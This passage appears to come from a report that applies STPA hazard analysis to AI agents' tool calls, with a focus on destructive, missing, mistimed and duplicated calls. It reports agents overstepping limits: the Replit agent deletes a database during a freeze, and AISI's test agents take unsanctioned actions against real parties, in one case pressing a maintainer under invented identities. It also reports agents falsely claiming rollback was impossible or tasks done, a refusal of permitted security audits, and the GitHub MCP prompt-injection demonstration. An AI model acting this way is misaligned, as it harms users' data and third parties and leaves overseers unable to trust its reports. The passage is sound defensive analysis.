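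When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to the call. But Crane adds that the listed rules matched Cursor's published instructions and those of his own project, so the model had apparently received written rules against destructive actions and made the call anyway.

### A freeze that the agent could break

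Written instructions also failed in July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an application with the agent. He had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

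After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data, deleting records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then falsely claimed that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr recovered the data.

As at PocketOS, the agent lacked authority, and here the user had explicitly forbidden the action. But the loss also happened because the database used during development was the one that held live records. SaaStr had assumed the two were separate, and if they had been, the same commands might have deleted only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, as SFist (2025) reports, announced that Replit would separate the databases. SaaStr welcomed the change but doubted that it would make a freeze enforceable, since an agent could still alter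 code that its user had told it to leave alone.

### The right target with the wrong content

The false claim about the rollback went to the right person, and SaaStr believes it nearly prevented the recovery. Access systems have difficulty catching errors like this, where the recipient is correct but the content is wrong. If the office agent is allowed to pay a certain supplier, a payment of any amount is within its permissions. A person or another program has to check the amount against the invoice, and the invoice against the order.

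The comparison is harder for a message. A checking program can look up whether an address belongs to a client, but to judge the text it would have to know which facts that client may see. With run_code, the content is an entire script. The office agent might start an authorised clean-up script on the right server with a cutoff date of 2026 instead of 2016, and the script would delete ten more years of records than the owner intended. One wrong digit in the content would widen the scope of the call, and the description "run the clean-up script" would not include it.

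### Harmless calls that add up to a leak

Doshi and colleagues argue that the risks of agents stem less from individual tool calls than from how tools, data flows and contexts combine. The GitHub leak they cite comes from Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a demonstration that security researchers ran on their own repositories, with no real victim.

The researchers connected Claude Desktop, a chat program running the model Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official tools for agents. The account had a public repository with a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. Anybody on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, so an attacker can put text there for an agent to find. Simon Willison's note, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, reproduces the beginning of the planted issue. The issue contained a complaint that the project's author was not widely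 known and a request to read the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter.

The user's own request was only to look at the open issues. The agent then took three steps:

1. It listed the issues in the public repository and so received the planted text.
2. It read the contents of the private repositories.
3. It opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. The text disclosed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

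The user might have wanted any one of these calls in another situation. By default, Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each call, but Invariant Labs observe that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who does confirm each call sees requests to list issues, read a file and propose a change, and would have to read the proposed text closely to notice the salary.

STPA does not need another type of unsafe control action (UCA) for such combinations, because the context can include what happened earlier. The entry would read, "The agent opens a pull request in a public repository when its text contains information from a private one." As with the calendar agent's email, the UCA is assigned to the call that sends the data, so the agent can still read private files when the user wants a summary of them.

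Invariant Labs propose a blunter rule, which allows an agent to use only one repository per session. A program compares each call with the earlier ones and blocks it if it names a different repository or owner. In the demonstration, this would have stopped the agent at the second step, without the program having to judge whether any text was private. However, the rule also prevents the agent from copying a correction from one of the user's projects to another. It covers only the GitHub calls on its list, so an agent that reads a private repository could still send out the contents if it has an email tool.

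Willison describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. An attack of this kind needs all three, so a designer can block it by removing any one. Improving the individual tools would not help much. According to Invariant Labs, GitHub's tools contained no flaw that GitHub could have fixed on its own servers.

### How often agents make such calls

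Victims' accounts show that these calls happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because few people write about a clean-up that went well. Developers measure the rates in artificial tasks and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents released with a model.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0% of cases, Opus 4.6 (the model Crane's agent was using) in 8.2%, and Mythos Preview in 0.8%. Anthropic also had models continue from points in recorded Claude Code sessions, and found Mythos Preview less destructive than Opus 4.6 in both conditions it tried. The company is "fairly confident" that the reckless behaviour it saw came from attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not from hidden goals.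 Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

A low rate can still matter to someone who uses an agent heavily. If an agent has the same probability r of failing in each of n independent situations, the probability of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.8%, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred situations is about 55%. Everyday work probably contains far fewer such situations than a test designed to provoke failures, so this is not a forecast for any particular firm. It does show why a firm comparing models' failure rates must also consider how often its agent will be in a position to destroy something.

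Newer models have not improved steadily. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7. In its later card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated that model's overall behaviour slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and acknowledged that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given its coding agent, Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol. It was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in simulated browsing and office work. OpenAI counts unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and getting around controls among these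 actions.

Another test grew out of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It gives the model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model acts beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without the commercial product's safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The strength of the 0% result depends on the number of trials. At the usual 95% confidence, no failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and no failures in 1,000 trials with up to about 0.3%. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In *AI #195* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figures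 already describe an older model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found out-of-scope actions on the live internet without looking for them. Its August 2026 *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity exercise that seven models attempted in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer for approval.

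These proportions are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, although similar behaviour also occurred in runs with correct instructions. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, so they are not independent events. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. A table of unsafe calls would have had to include this limit as a context, in which the agent contacts a person or changes a system that is not part of the exercise.

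*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes four kinds of milder cases from the developer's own work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

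AISI likewise found no resulting harm. The attempted code change failed because a human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

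## Calls the agent should have made and did not

Unsafe control actions (UCAs) of the "not given" type are easy to overlook because an agent's log records only the calls it made. If the agent fails to send a required message, for example, the log has no entry for the reviewer to check, as it would for a wrongful deletion. A reviewer who doesn't know which calls the agent should have made can read the whole log, find every call correct, and miss the error.

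An agent can cause harm by doing nothing, because an office has no safe resting state like that of a lathe that is switched off. Debts fall due and outsiders can keep opening an unprotected folder while the agent does nothing. The agent's calls also create obligations. Once it has changed an order, somebody has to tell the supplier, so stopping after the first call can do more harm than never starting. The people supervising the agent can make the same kind of error, for instance by not sending a stop command.

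### The supplier who was not told

Suppose the firm in the invented office example has ordered forty chairs for 12 May, and the supplier has confirmed the date. The owner then learns that the building will be closed that day and asks the office agent to move the delivery to 19 May. The agent uses run_code to run a script that changes the date in the firm's order book. The script returns a success message, and the agent tells the owner that the delivery is now on 19 May. But it does not call send_message to ask the supplier to change the date, so the driver arrives on 12 May to a locked door, and the firm has to pay for a second trip.

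None of the firm's four hazards covers this, so the analyst adds another, H-5: a supplier is working to terms that the firm has changed. The UCA is:

The office agent does not call send_message to notify the supplier when it has changed the delivery date of an order the supplier has confirmed and the supplier does not know the new date (H-5).

The owner never asked for a message, and one could argue that the agent did exactly what it was told. That matters for assigning blame, but the driver still finds a locked door. What makes the message obligatory is the state of the order and what the supplier knows:

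| Situation | Must the agent tell the supplier? |
|---|---|
| The supplier has confirmed 12 May, and the order book now shows 19 May. | Yes |
| The supplier proposed the change to 19 May. | No, because it already knows the date. |
| The order is a draft that the supplier has never received. | No, because nobody is working to the old date. |
| The script failed, and the order book still shows 12 May. | Not yet, but the agent must tell the owner about the failure. |

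The event log for the accident has two lines:

- 09:14: run_code changes the delivery date of order 118 from 12 May to 19 May. Result: success.
- 09:15: The agent tells the owner that the delivery is now on 19 May.

A checking program can detect the omission by looking for the call that should accompany the change. For every successful date change, it looks up the supplier and searches for a later message to that supplier with the order number and the new date:

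changed(i, order, date) ⇒ there is a j > i such that sent(j, supplier(order), order, date)

Here i and j are positions in the log. The program can report the message as missing only when the run ends, because the agent could still send it until then. The program also needs more than a list of tool names, since an entry that read only "run_code, success" would hide the change of date. It needs the order book to identify the supplier and check whether the supplier has confirmed. If the owner has already telephoned the supplier, the program will raise a false alarm.

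The constraint requires the office agent to send a changed delivery date to the supplier before reporting the change as done, if the supplier has confirmed the order and does not yet know the new date.

Doshi and colleagues derive a similar rule for their calendar agent. Attendees value timely news of changes to a meeting, so a delay is a loss, and the agent must follow each update_event call with one send_email to every attendee. They put this rule on a "mustlist" of required calls, for a program outside the agent to enforce. The rule is easy to check because it does not depend on what the attendees already know. But taken literally, it would also require an email to everyone when the agent corrects a spelling mistake in a meeting's title.

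### What can be missing

The unsent message is a follow-up that the agent left out. Other omissions leave different traces in the log, as these invented examples show:

| What is missing | What the office agent does | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| A required follow-up, such as a notice, backup or rollback | It runs a script that damages the price list and does not restore the previous version (H-1). | A change with no later repair |
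| A check | It pays an invoice without comparing it with the order (H-3). | A payment with no earlier look-up |
| A question to the user | The owner writes "pay Miller", and it picks one of two suppliers with that name (H-3). | A request and a payment, with no question in between |
| A report of a problem | The bank rejects a payment three times, and it tells nobody (H-3). | Repeated errors, then the end of the run |
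| A valid task, which the agent refuses | It will not delete a former employee's medical file, although the firm no longer needs it and outsiders can open it (H-2). | A refusal and no call |
| A call that the agent reports as done | It tells the owner that it has paid an invoice, but it never called pay_invoice (H-3). | A claim with no matching call |

A skipped check is a borderline case because it causes harm only through a later action. If an agent fails to look up an order and then pays the wrong invoice, a strict analyst would record the payment as the unsafe control action and the skipped look-up as a loss scenario that explains it. A false report makes a missing call harder to correct, though it is not a missing call itself. The owner relies on the agent's final answer for feedback, so if the agent falsely reports that it paid an invoice, the owner has no reason to pay it.

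### Skipped steps and checks

In one test of agents that had to follow written procedures, the agents omitted required calls far more often than they made forbidden ones. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) generated 285 tasks from manuals in six domains, including hardware purchasing, airline bookings and cabin safety. For each task, they produced checks that a program could apply to the agent's log, such as "this call must appear" or "this call must come before that one". They ran six small or inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, five times on every task.

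The agents failed 10,895 checks. In 58% of these failures, the agent never made a required call with the right arguments, and in another 18%, a call named in an ordering rule was missing. The agent made a forbidden call in 20% and made the right calls in the wrong order in 2%. These percentages depend on how many checks of each kind the tasks contained. A call with a wrong argument also counts as missing here, whereas STPA would count it as given.

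Most of the frequently skipped calls were look-ups. In one retail task, a customer wanted to exchange an item in an order that could no longer be modified. Qwen3.6, the strongest of the six models overall, looked up the customer, the order and the items, discovered that the order could not be modified, and changed nothing. Two smaller models looked up only the order, tried to modify it, and failed in all five attempts.

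A skipped check may also have contributed to the loss of Alexey Grigorev's course platform. Comparing the state file with the duplicates he wanted to remove would have revealed the error.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call the safety-critical actions that an agent should perform "obligations". They examined coding agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, counting only runs whose code worked. On average, 51% of these runs left an obligation unfulfilled and 32% contained a forbidden action, and a run could do both. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned the labels.

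An agent can fail to meet some of these obligations without omitting a tool call. In one run, the agent added a "remember me" function to a website's login but wrote no check to reject expired sessions, so an old cookie still worked. STPA would classify this as a call with the wrong content, because the agent did make the call that wrote the code. In another of their examples, the agent left a decrypted backup on a shared machine. That is a missing call in the strict sense, since the agent never made the call to delete the file.

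Feng and colleagues also tested guard models, which are language models that monitor an agent's behaviour. On 120 logs with known omissions, the three existing guard models found at most 5.6% of the obligations. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49%. Five models found an average of 43% of the obligations when the agent took at most four actions after the obligation arose, but only 25% when it took more than sixteen.

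An agent may also skip a check because nothing seems wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials with tools that sometimes failed. The models treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Instructing them to check after every call did not eliminate this difference. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where there were none. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro returned an online purchase, received a forged confirmation and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

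### Questions and refusals

To test whether agents ask for missing information, researchers remove details from a task and let the agent question a simulated user. *LHAW* (2026) did this with long tasks and classified the questions. Across all models, agents asked for too little clarification in 26% of the trials where they asked questions, and in 48% of such trials where the task failed. These rates exclude trials in which the agent asked nothing, so they may understate the problem.

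Asking seems to help agents finish tasks more than it helps them respect limits. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how agents would perform if they received the information they requested. Agents whose goal lacked information had succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often than agents whose goal was ambiguous, but in the estimates they succeeded 5 points more often. The estimates showed little improvement in constraint violations. If the office agent asked "Which Miller?", the answer might help it pay the right supplier but not stop it from paying more than the agreed limit.

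Refusals also occur in ordinary work. In a test of file reviews described below, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused a security audit, an infrastructure review and a release check, which the other models carried out. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes failed to act for no obvious reason. In 21% of its failures on Anand and colleagues' cabin-safety tasks, it returned text without calling a tool. The researchers suspect that the very long manual caused this but did not test it.

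### Calls reported but never made

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares what customer-service agents told simulated customers with the state of the database afterwards. It covers 9,876 conversations from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical case, the agent tells the customer it has issued a refund, but the database has no record of one. False claims like this made up just under half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, or about one in ten of all conversations in those two areas. These figures also include cases where the agent made a call but got its content wrong.

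In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, only 3% of failures involved a false claim. Advani does not treat this as proof that independent checks help, because the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

Language models were poor at detecting false claims of success. Advani measured detection by the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best judge reached only 0.64, apparently because the judges took confident closing words as evidence of completion. A simple statistical classifier reached about 0.83. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms. In a second set of tasks, with older models, agents that falsely claimed success had often read a great deal and changed nothing.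 A program could catch that pattern by comparing the claim with the calls, without judging any prose.

Newer models also overstate their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. The files fit in the models' context windows, and a file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent, yet agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in about half of the incomplete runs, and in about another quarter they did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

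Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 everyday sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This percentage doesn't measure how many sessions contained an inaccurate self-report.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) documents a case similar to the unsent message. An agent merged code changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had created a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The agent had not pushed to that branch, so somebody still had to deliver the changes.

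### Fewer unwanted calls, more missing ones

A rule that the office agent must never message anyone outside the firm would stop it from sending a client's tax return to a stranger, but it would also stop it from messaging the chair supplier. Doshi and colleagues' calendar example has the same conflict. As a cautious option, they suggest blocking send_email after list_events so that no private details can reach an email. But the agent has to list the events to find a clash, so this would also block the notices that their mustlist requires.

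In experiments on escalation, where an agent hands a problem to a person, agents have both persisted too long and escalated unnecessarily. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents met unrecoverable faults and temporary faults that cleared after two failed calls. Without an escalation tool, they kept working on the unrecoverable faults long after they had enough evidence to stop. With the tool they stopped much sooner, but in ten runs they escalated a temporary fault without attempting a repair. Nine of these runs were by one model, Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. In Anand and colleagues' airline, retail and telecom tasks, the most common forbidden call was a transfer to a human in cases the agents should have handled themselves.

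Models differ in whether they ask too much or too little. In *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in 38% of the trials with questions, while Gemini models clarified too little in 31%. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) mixed tasks that required a tool with tasks that the model should have answered directly. Llama 3.1 models tended to call a tool every time, which would earn a perfect score on a test that counted only missing calls. Questions also take up the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as the number of questions rose. A model trained to choose useful questions matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

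Stricter rules do not always make an agent less useful. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested programs that block calls according to fixed rules. Agents broke the rules in 20% to 78% of runs without these programs. The programs made such violations impossible, and task performance did not fall on any of the three benchmarks. Such rules probably reduce an agent's usefulness very little when they block a call only under specific conditions and leave the tool otherwise available.

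Prompting an agent to take actions it has missed can also make its solutions safer without breaking many of them. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model to spot unfulfilled obligations and had it advise a coding agent once, when the agent first tried to finish. Over 186 tasks, the share of solutions that both worked and passed the safety tests rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, while the share that worked, whether safe or not, barely changed, from 27.4% to 26.9%. A general reminder to recheck for safety problems raised the first figure only to 8.1%, so most of the gain came from naming the missing action. Of the 39 solutions that had worked but were unsafe, 16 became safe and three stopped working.

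## Calls made too early, too late, twice or in the wrong order

A tool call can be correct in every argument and still be unsafe because of when the agent makes it. An analyst can usually distinguish such a call from one the agent should never have made by asking whether the same call would be right at another time. For example, paying a genuine invoice while the owner is still querying the amount is a timing error because the payment would be right once the owner approved it, whereas paying for goods the firm never ordered would be wrong at any time.

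The type has four forms. The examples are again invented, and each constraint applies to the office agent.

| Form | What the office agent does | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction or approval is complete | It pays an invoice while the owner is still checking the amount (H-3). | It must not pay an invoice until the owner has approved the final amount. |
| After a cancellation or a change in the facts | The owner cancels a clean-up because of a tax audit, and it deletes the files anyway (H-1). | It must not delete files for a clean-up that the owner has cancelled. |
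| In the wrong order with other calls | It runs the script that empties the old client database before the one that copies the clients to the new database (H-1). | It must not empty the old database until the copy is complete. |
| Repeated | It pays the same invoice twice (H-3). | It must not pay an invoice again unless the earlier payment has failed for good. |

In Carlucci and colleagues' table, the row for writing code covers both starting too early and a cancelled task. Alexey Grigorev's accident with his course platform began when Terraform ran before he had copied over its state file.

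A late call is also a missing call until the agent makes it. A separate entry for lateness is still useful because the call may no longer be right when the agent makes it. If the office agent forgets an invoice for a week, the bookkeeper may pay it by hand, and the agent then pays it a second time.

### An invoice paid twice

Suppose the office agent has to pay an invoice for 4,800 euros that falls due today.

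| Time | What happens | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent calls pay_invoice for 4,800 euros. | It has sent a request. |
| 10:00:04 | The bank transfers the money, but its confirmation gets lost. | Nothing new |
| 10:00:30 | The software that runs the agent stops waiting and reports a timeout. | No answer came within 30 seconds. |
| 10:00:38 | The agent calls pay_invoice again with the same arguments. | It has sent a second request. |
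| 10:00:41 | The bank transfers another 4,800 euros and confirms it. | A payment succeeded. |
| 10:00:50 | The agent tells the owner that the invoice is paid. | Nothing new |

The supplier now has 9,600 euros, and nothing in the agent's record shows a second transfer. The UCA is:

The office agent calls pay_invoice when the bank has already executed or is still processing an earlier payment of the same invoice (H-3).

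Forbidding every second attempt would create a different danger, since a timeout has at least three possible explanations and the agent sees the same message in each case:

| What happened to the first request | Paying again | Not paying again |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the bank. | Correct | The debt goes unpaid (H-3). |
| The bank executed it, and the confirmation got lost. | The firm pays twice (H-3). | Correct |
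| It is waiting in the bank's system. | The firm pays twice (H-3). | Correct |

The agent can check the account's list of transfers before it tries again. This identifies the second case, but the payment is missing from the list in both the first and the third. The constraint therefore has to cover requests that are still on their way. The office agent must not pay an invoice again until it has established that the earlier payment did not go through and no longer can.

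STPA has no separate type for repetition, so an analyst has to place a repeated action in one of its four types. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, treat actions "out of order or more often than allowed" as one kind of failure, and one of their examples is an approval used twice. A second payment of the same debt fits equally well under "given", because the debt no longer exists and the agent should not have made the call.

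Where an analyst records a duplicate payment can affect the resulting rule. An entry under "given" suggests a rule about the state of the invoice, such as "do not pay an invoice that is already paid", while an entry under "order" suggests a rule about numbers, such as "never make more payments than the owner has approved". Suppose the owner has approved the first of two instalments and the agent pays it twice by mistake. The invoice was not fully paid after the first transfer, so only the rule about numbers would block the second. The analyst can record the duplicate payment in one cell and refer to it from the other, provided the resulting rule covers both the invoice's state and the number of payments.

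### What agents do after a timeout

Many methods for making agents more reliable have the model reflect on a failed step and try again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that these methods do not handle an action that succeeded without the agent's knowledge. If a payment goes through but the reply is lost, the agent pays again when it retries.

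*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked with simulated services for charging customers, sending emails, publishing posts, opening support tickets, storing data and releasing software. The simulation made selected calls fail in controlled ways and recorded what each service did. The instructions for every task were to perform each action exactly once.

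When the service had acted and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked whether it had taken effect before trying again. The rate rose to 56% when the request was still in transit and took effect 90 seconds later, because the models checked too early, found nothing and sent the request again.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem if the delay has no known limit. An agent that always completes the task when its first request is lost must send a second request at some point, say within ten minutes. If the first request is instead delayed by an hour, the agent observes the same things during those ten minutes, so it still sends a second request, and both take effect.

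A known limit on the delay makes waiting safe. The agent can then look at:

time of the call + longest possible delay + time until the list shows new entries

If the bank processes every request within two minutes and its list of transfers is up to three minutes behind, the office agent can safely check five minutes after its call. Li tested software that enforces such a wait. With the fixed delay of 90 seconds and an assumed limit of two minutes, 99% of runs ended with the right result. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% did, even with an assumed limit of an hour, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

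Agents that waited without being told to did worse. All 123 that waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed request caused a duplicate. In nearly all these runs, the service's list was known to lag, and the agents waited for the length of that lag, counted from the error message. They should have counted from the moment the request took effect, which they could not know. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, has a similar category, premature observation, in which the agent looks while the screen is still in a temporary state.

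An unreliable way to check whether an action went through can be worse than none. In faults where the service had acted, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the ordinary actions they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they had no way to check, they asked a human operator in 87% of runs. However, the simulated operator could see exactly what had happened to each request, which a real bookkeeper often can't.

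The 56% covers all the services, so it is not a rate of double payments. The simulated charging service accepts a request identifier, which lets it recognise a repeated request. Li found duplicates in only 1.5% of runs where the action had this protection. A payment tool without it would probably have a duplicate rate closer to that of emails and posts.

The repetition can also come from outside the agent. Programmers often use libraries that automatically resend a request after a timeout without telling the model. When Li added such retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In another test, the network delivered a single request twice and no error appeared. 74% of the strongest models' runs ended with a duplicate.

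An STPA analyst would record these two cases differently from the office agent's second call. With automatic retries, the library is the source of the UCA, so a rule about the model's behaviour would not cover it. When the network delivers one request twice, no controller has given an unsafe command, so the analyst would write a loss scenario in which a correct command has the wrong effect on the controlled process.

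In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) found similar errors in everyday tasks across nine simulated apps, including the payment service Venmo. In some runs, an agent tried to make a change and got a server error that did not show whether the change had gone through. On average across 16 models, agents mishandled the error in 49.7% of these runs, either by repeating a change that had gone through or by failing to repeat one that had not. There was a duplicate effect in 41.3% of the mishandled runs, and the app refused the repeat in 51.2%.

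The error affected the strongest models much less. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of tasks without the error and 96.2% with it, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash's completion rate fell from 92.4% to 76.7%. An app that rejects repeated calls also protects its users when a weaker model repeats one, but the agent has still made the same mistake.

The order in which options are listed can change whether an agent retries a call. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what models chose to do after a timeout when the tool's description did not specify how reliable looking up the result would be. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was listed first. The difference came mainly from two of the four tasks.

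Owners can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they repeated an action. The office agent's owner would more likely find the second 4,800 euros on a bank statement.

### New bank details

Now suppose the payment goes through at the first attempt, but the supplier's bank details change just before it.

| Time | What happens |
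|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The office agent reads the supplier's account number in the firm's records and confirms that it matches the invoice. |
| 11:00:12 | The bookkeeper, who has telephoned the supplier, enters its new account number. |
| 11:00:20 | The agent calls pay_invoice with the old number. |

The money goes to an account the supplier no longer uses, and the debt remains unpaid. The UCA is that the office agent calls pay_invoice with an account number that the firm has replaced (H-3). The constraint is that the office agent must pay a supplier only into the account listed in the firm's confirmed records at the moment of the transfer.

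The agent's check was correct when the agent made it, but the situation changed before it acted. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In its classic form, a program confirms that a user may open a file, an attacker makes the file's name point to another file, and the program then opens whatever the name points to. Operating systems reduce the danger by combining the check and the opening into one step, or by having the program keep a reference to the original file instead of looking up its name again.

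For an agent, the gap runs from the observation to the action that relies on it:

gap = time of the action − time of the observation

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) notes that the gap between observation and action lasts at least as long as the model takes to answer. The software has to send the observation to the model and wait for its answer before carrying out the call. If the agent checks an account number and then does several other things before paying, each extra round lengthens the gap.

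A rough calculation shows when this matters. If changes occur at random, the probability of at least one during the gap is:

1 − e^(−gap ÷ average time between changes)

If a price changes once a minute on average, the probability that it changes in the ten seconds between an agent reading it and acting on it is about 15%, rising to about 63% over six rounds of ten seconds. A supplier's bank details might change once in several years, so an accidental change within ten seconds is very unlikely. The formula does not apply to an attacker, who can choose when to change the details, or to an agent that reads them on Monday and pays on Friday.

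### Purchases at a price the user did not accept

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published the first study of these flaws in language-model agents, *Mind the Gap*. They examined 66 tasks from an existing test set covering banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. In 56 of the tasks, they found an early call that read something and a later call that assumed it had not changed. This does not mean that an attack would have succeeded in all 56.

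The paper then tests three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced the number of such plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for dangerous pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the original tasks and 14% in the agent's own plans. The third defence fused two tools into one to remove the model's reasoning step between them, which shortened the average gap between the two operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. This drop is hard to interpret because the paper does not explain why it found a vulnerability in only 12% of executed runs when 55 of the 66 plans had one.

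Research on the problem is still sparse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey of security for coding agents, listed only two papers in this category, *Mind the Gap* and a later study of browser agents.

Browser agents provide the clearest evidence about purchases. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine invented web pages and five real websites whose contents changed while the agent was planning. In one case, the user wanted a ticket for no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked "buy". On other pages, an auction bid changed, a share price reversed its trend or an item sold out.

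In every case where the user had agreed to a purchase only within a price limit, all ten agents bought after the price had risen above it. In STPA terms, the agents made the purchase too late.

Seven agents clicked on screen positions, so an advertisement that appeared at the last moment could receive a click meant for something else. The other three selected a named page element, so their clicks still reached the right button after the layout moved. Selecting by name did not help with the ticket, because the button was the right one and only the price had changed.

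The agents also failed when they took too long to submit a one-time password shown on the page and it expired. An agent that then requests a new code can repeat this failure indefinitely, since the new code may expire during the next round of planning.

These experiments show that capable agents can pay twice or buy against the user's conditions, but not how often agents buy at the wrong price in ordinary use. Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on the invented pages to occur during planning, and on the real websites observers stopped any run that seemed likely to do harm. The payments in the tests by Li and by Lia and Dipta were simulated. A firm would need records from actual use to estimate its own losses.

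### Another look before the call

Warning the model is not enough. Jiang and colleagues added a sentence to one agent's instructions telling it to be careful about page changes, and the agent failed as often as before. The warning could not help when the page changed after the agent had looked at it.

A program that watches the page while the model is planning worked better. Just before the click, the program checks whether anything relevant has changed. If so, it cancels the action and informs the user. This prevented the failure in all 14 cases, each repeated ten times, and added less than 0.05 seconds per round. It reduced the gap between checking the page and clicking from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds, but could not close it completely because browsers have no command that does both in a single step. The program also cancels actions after harmless changes, so a page that keeps loading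 new advertisements could interrupt the agent repeatedly.

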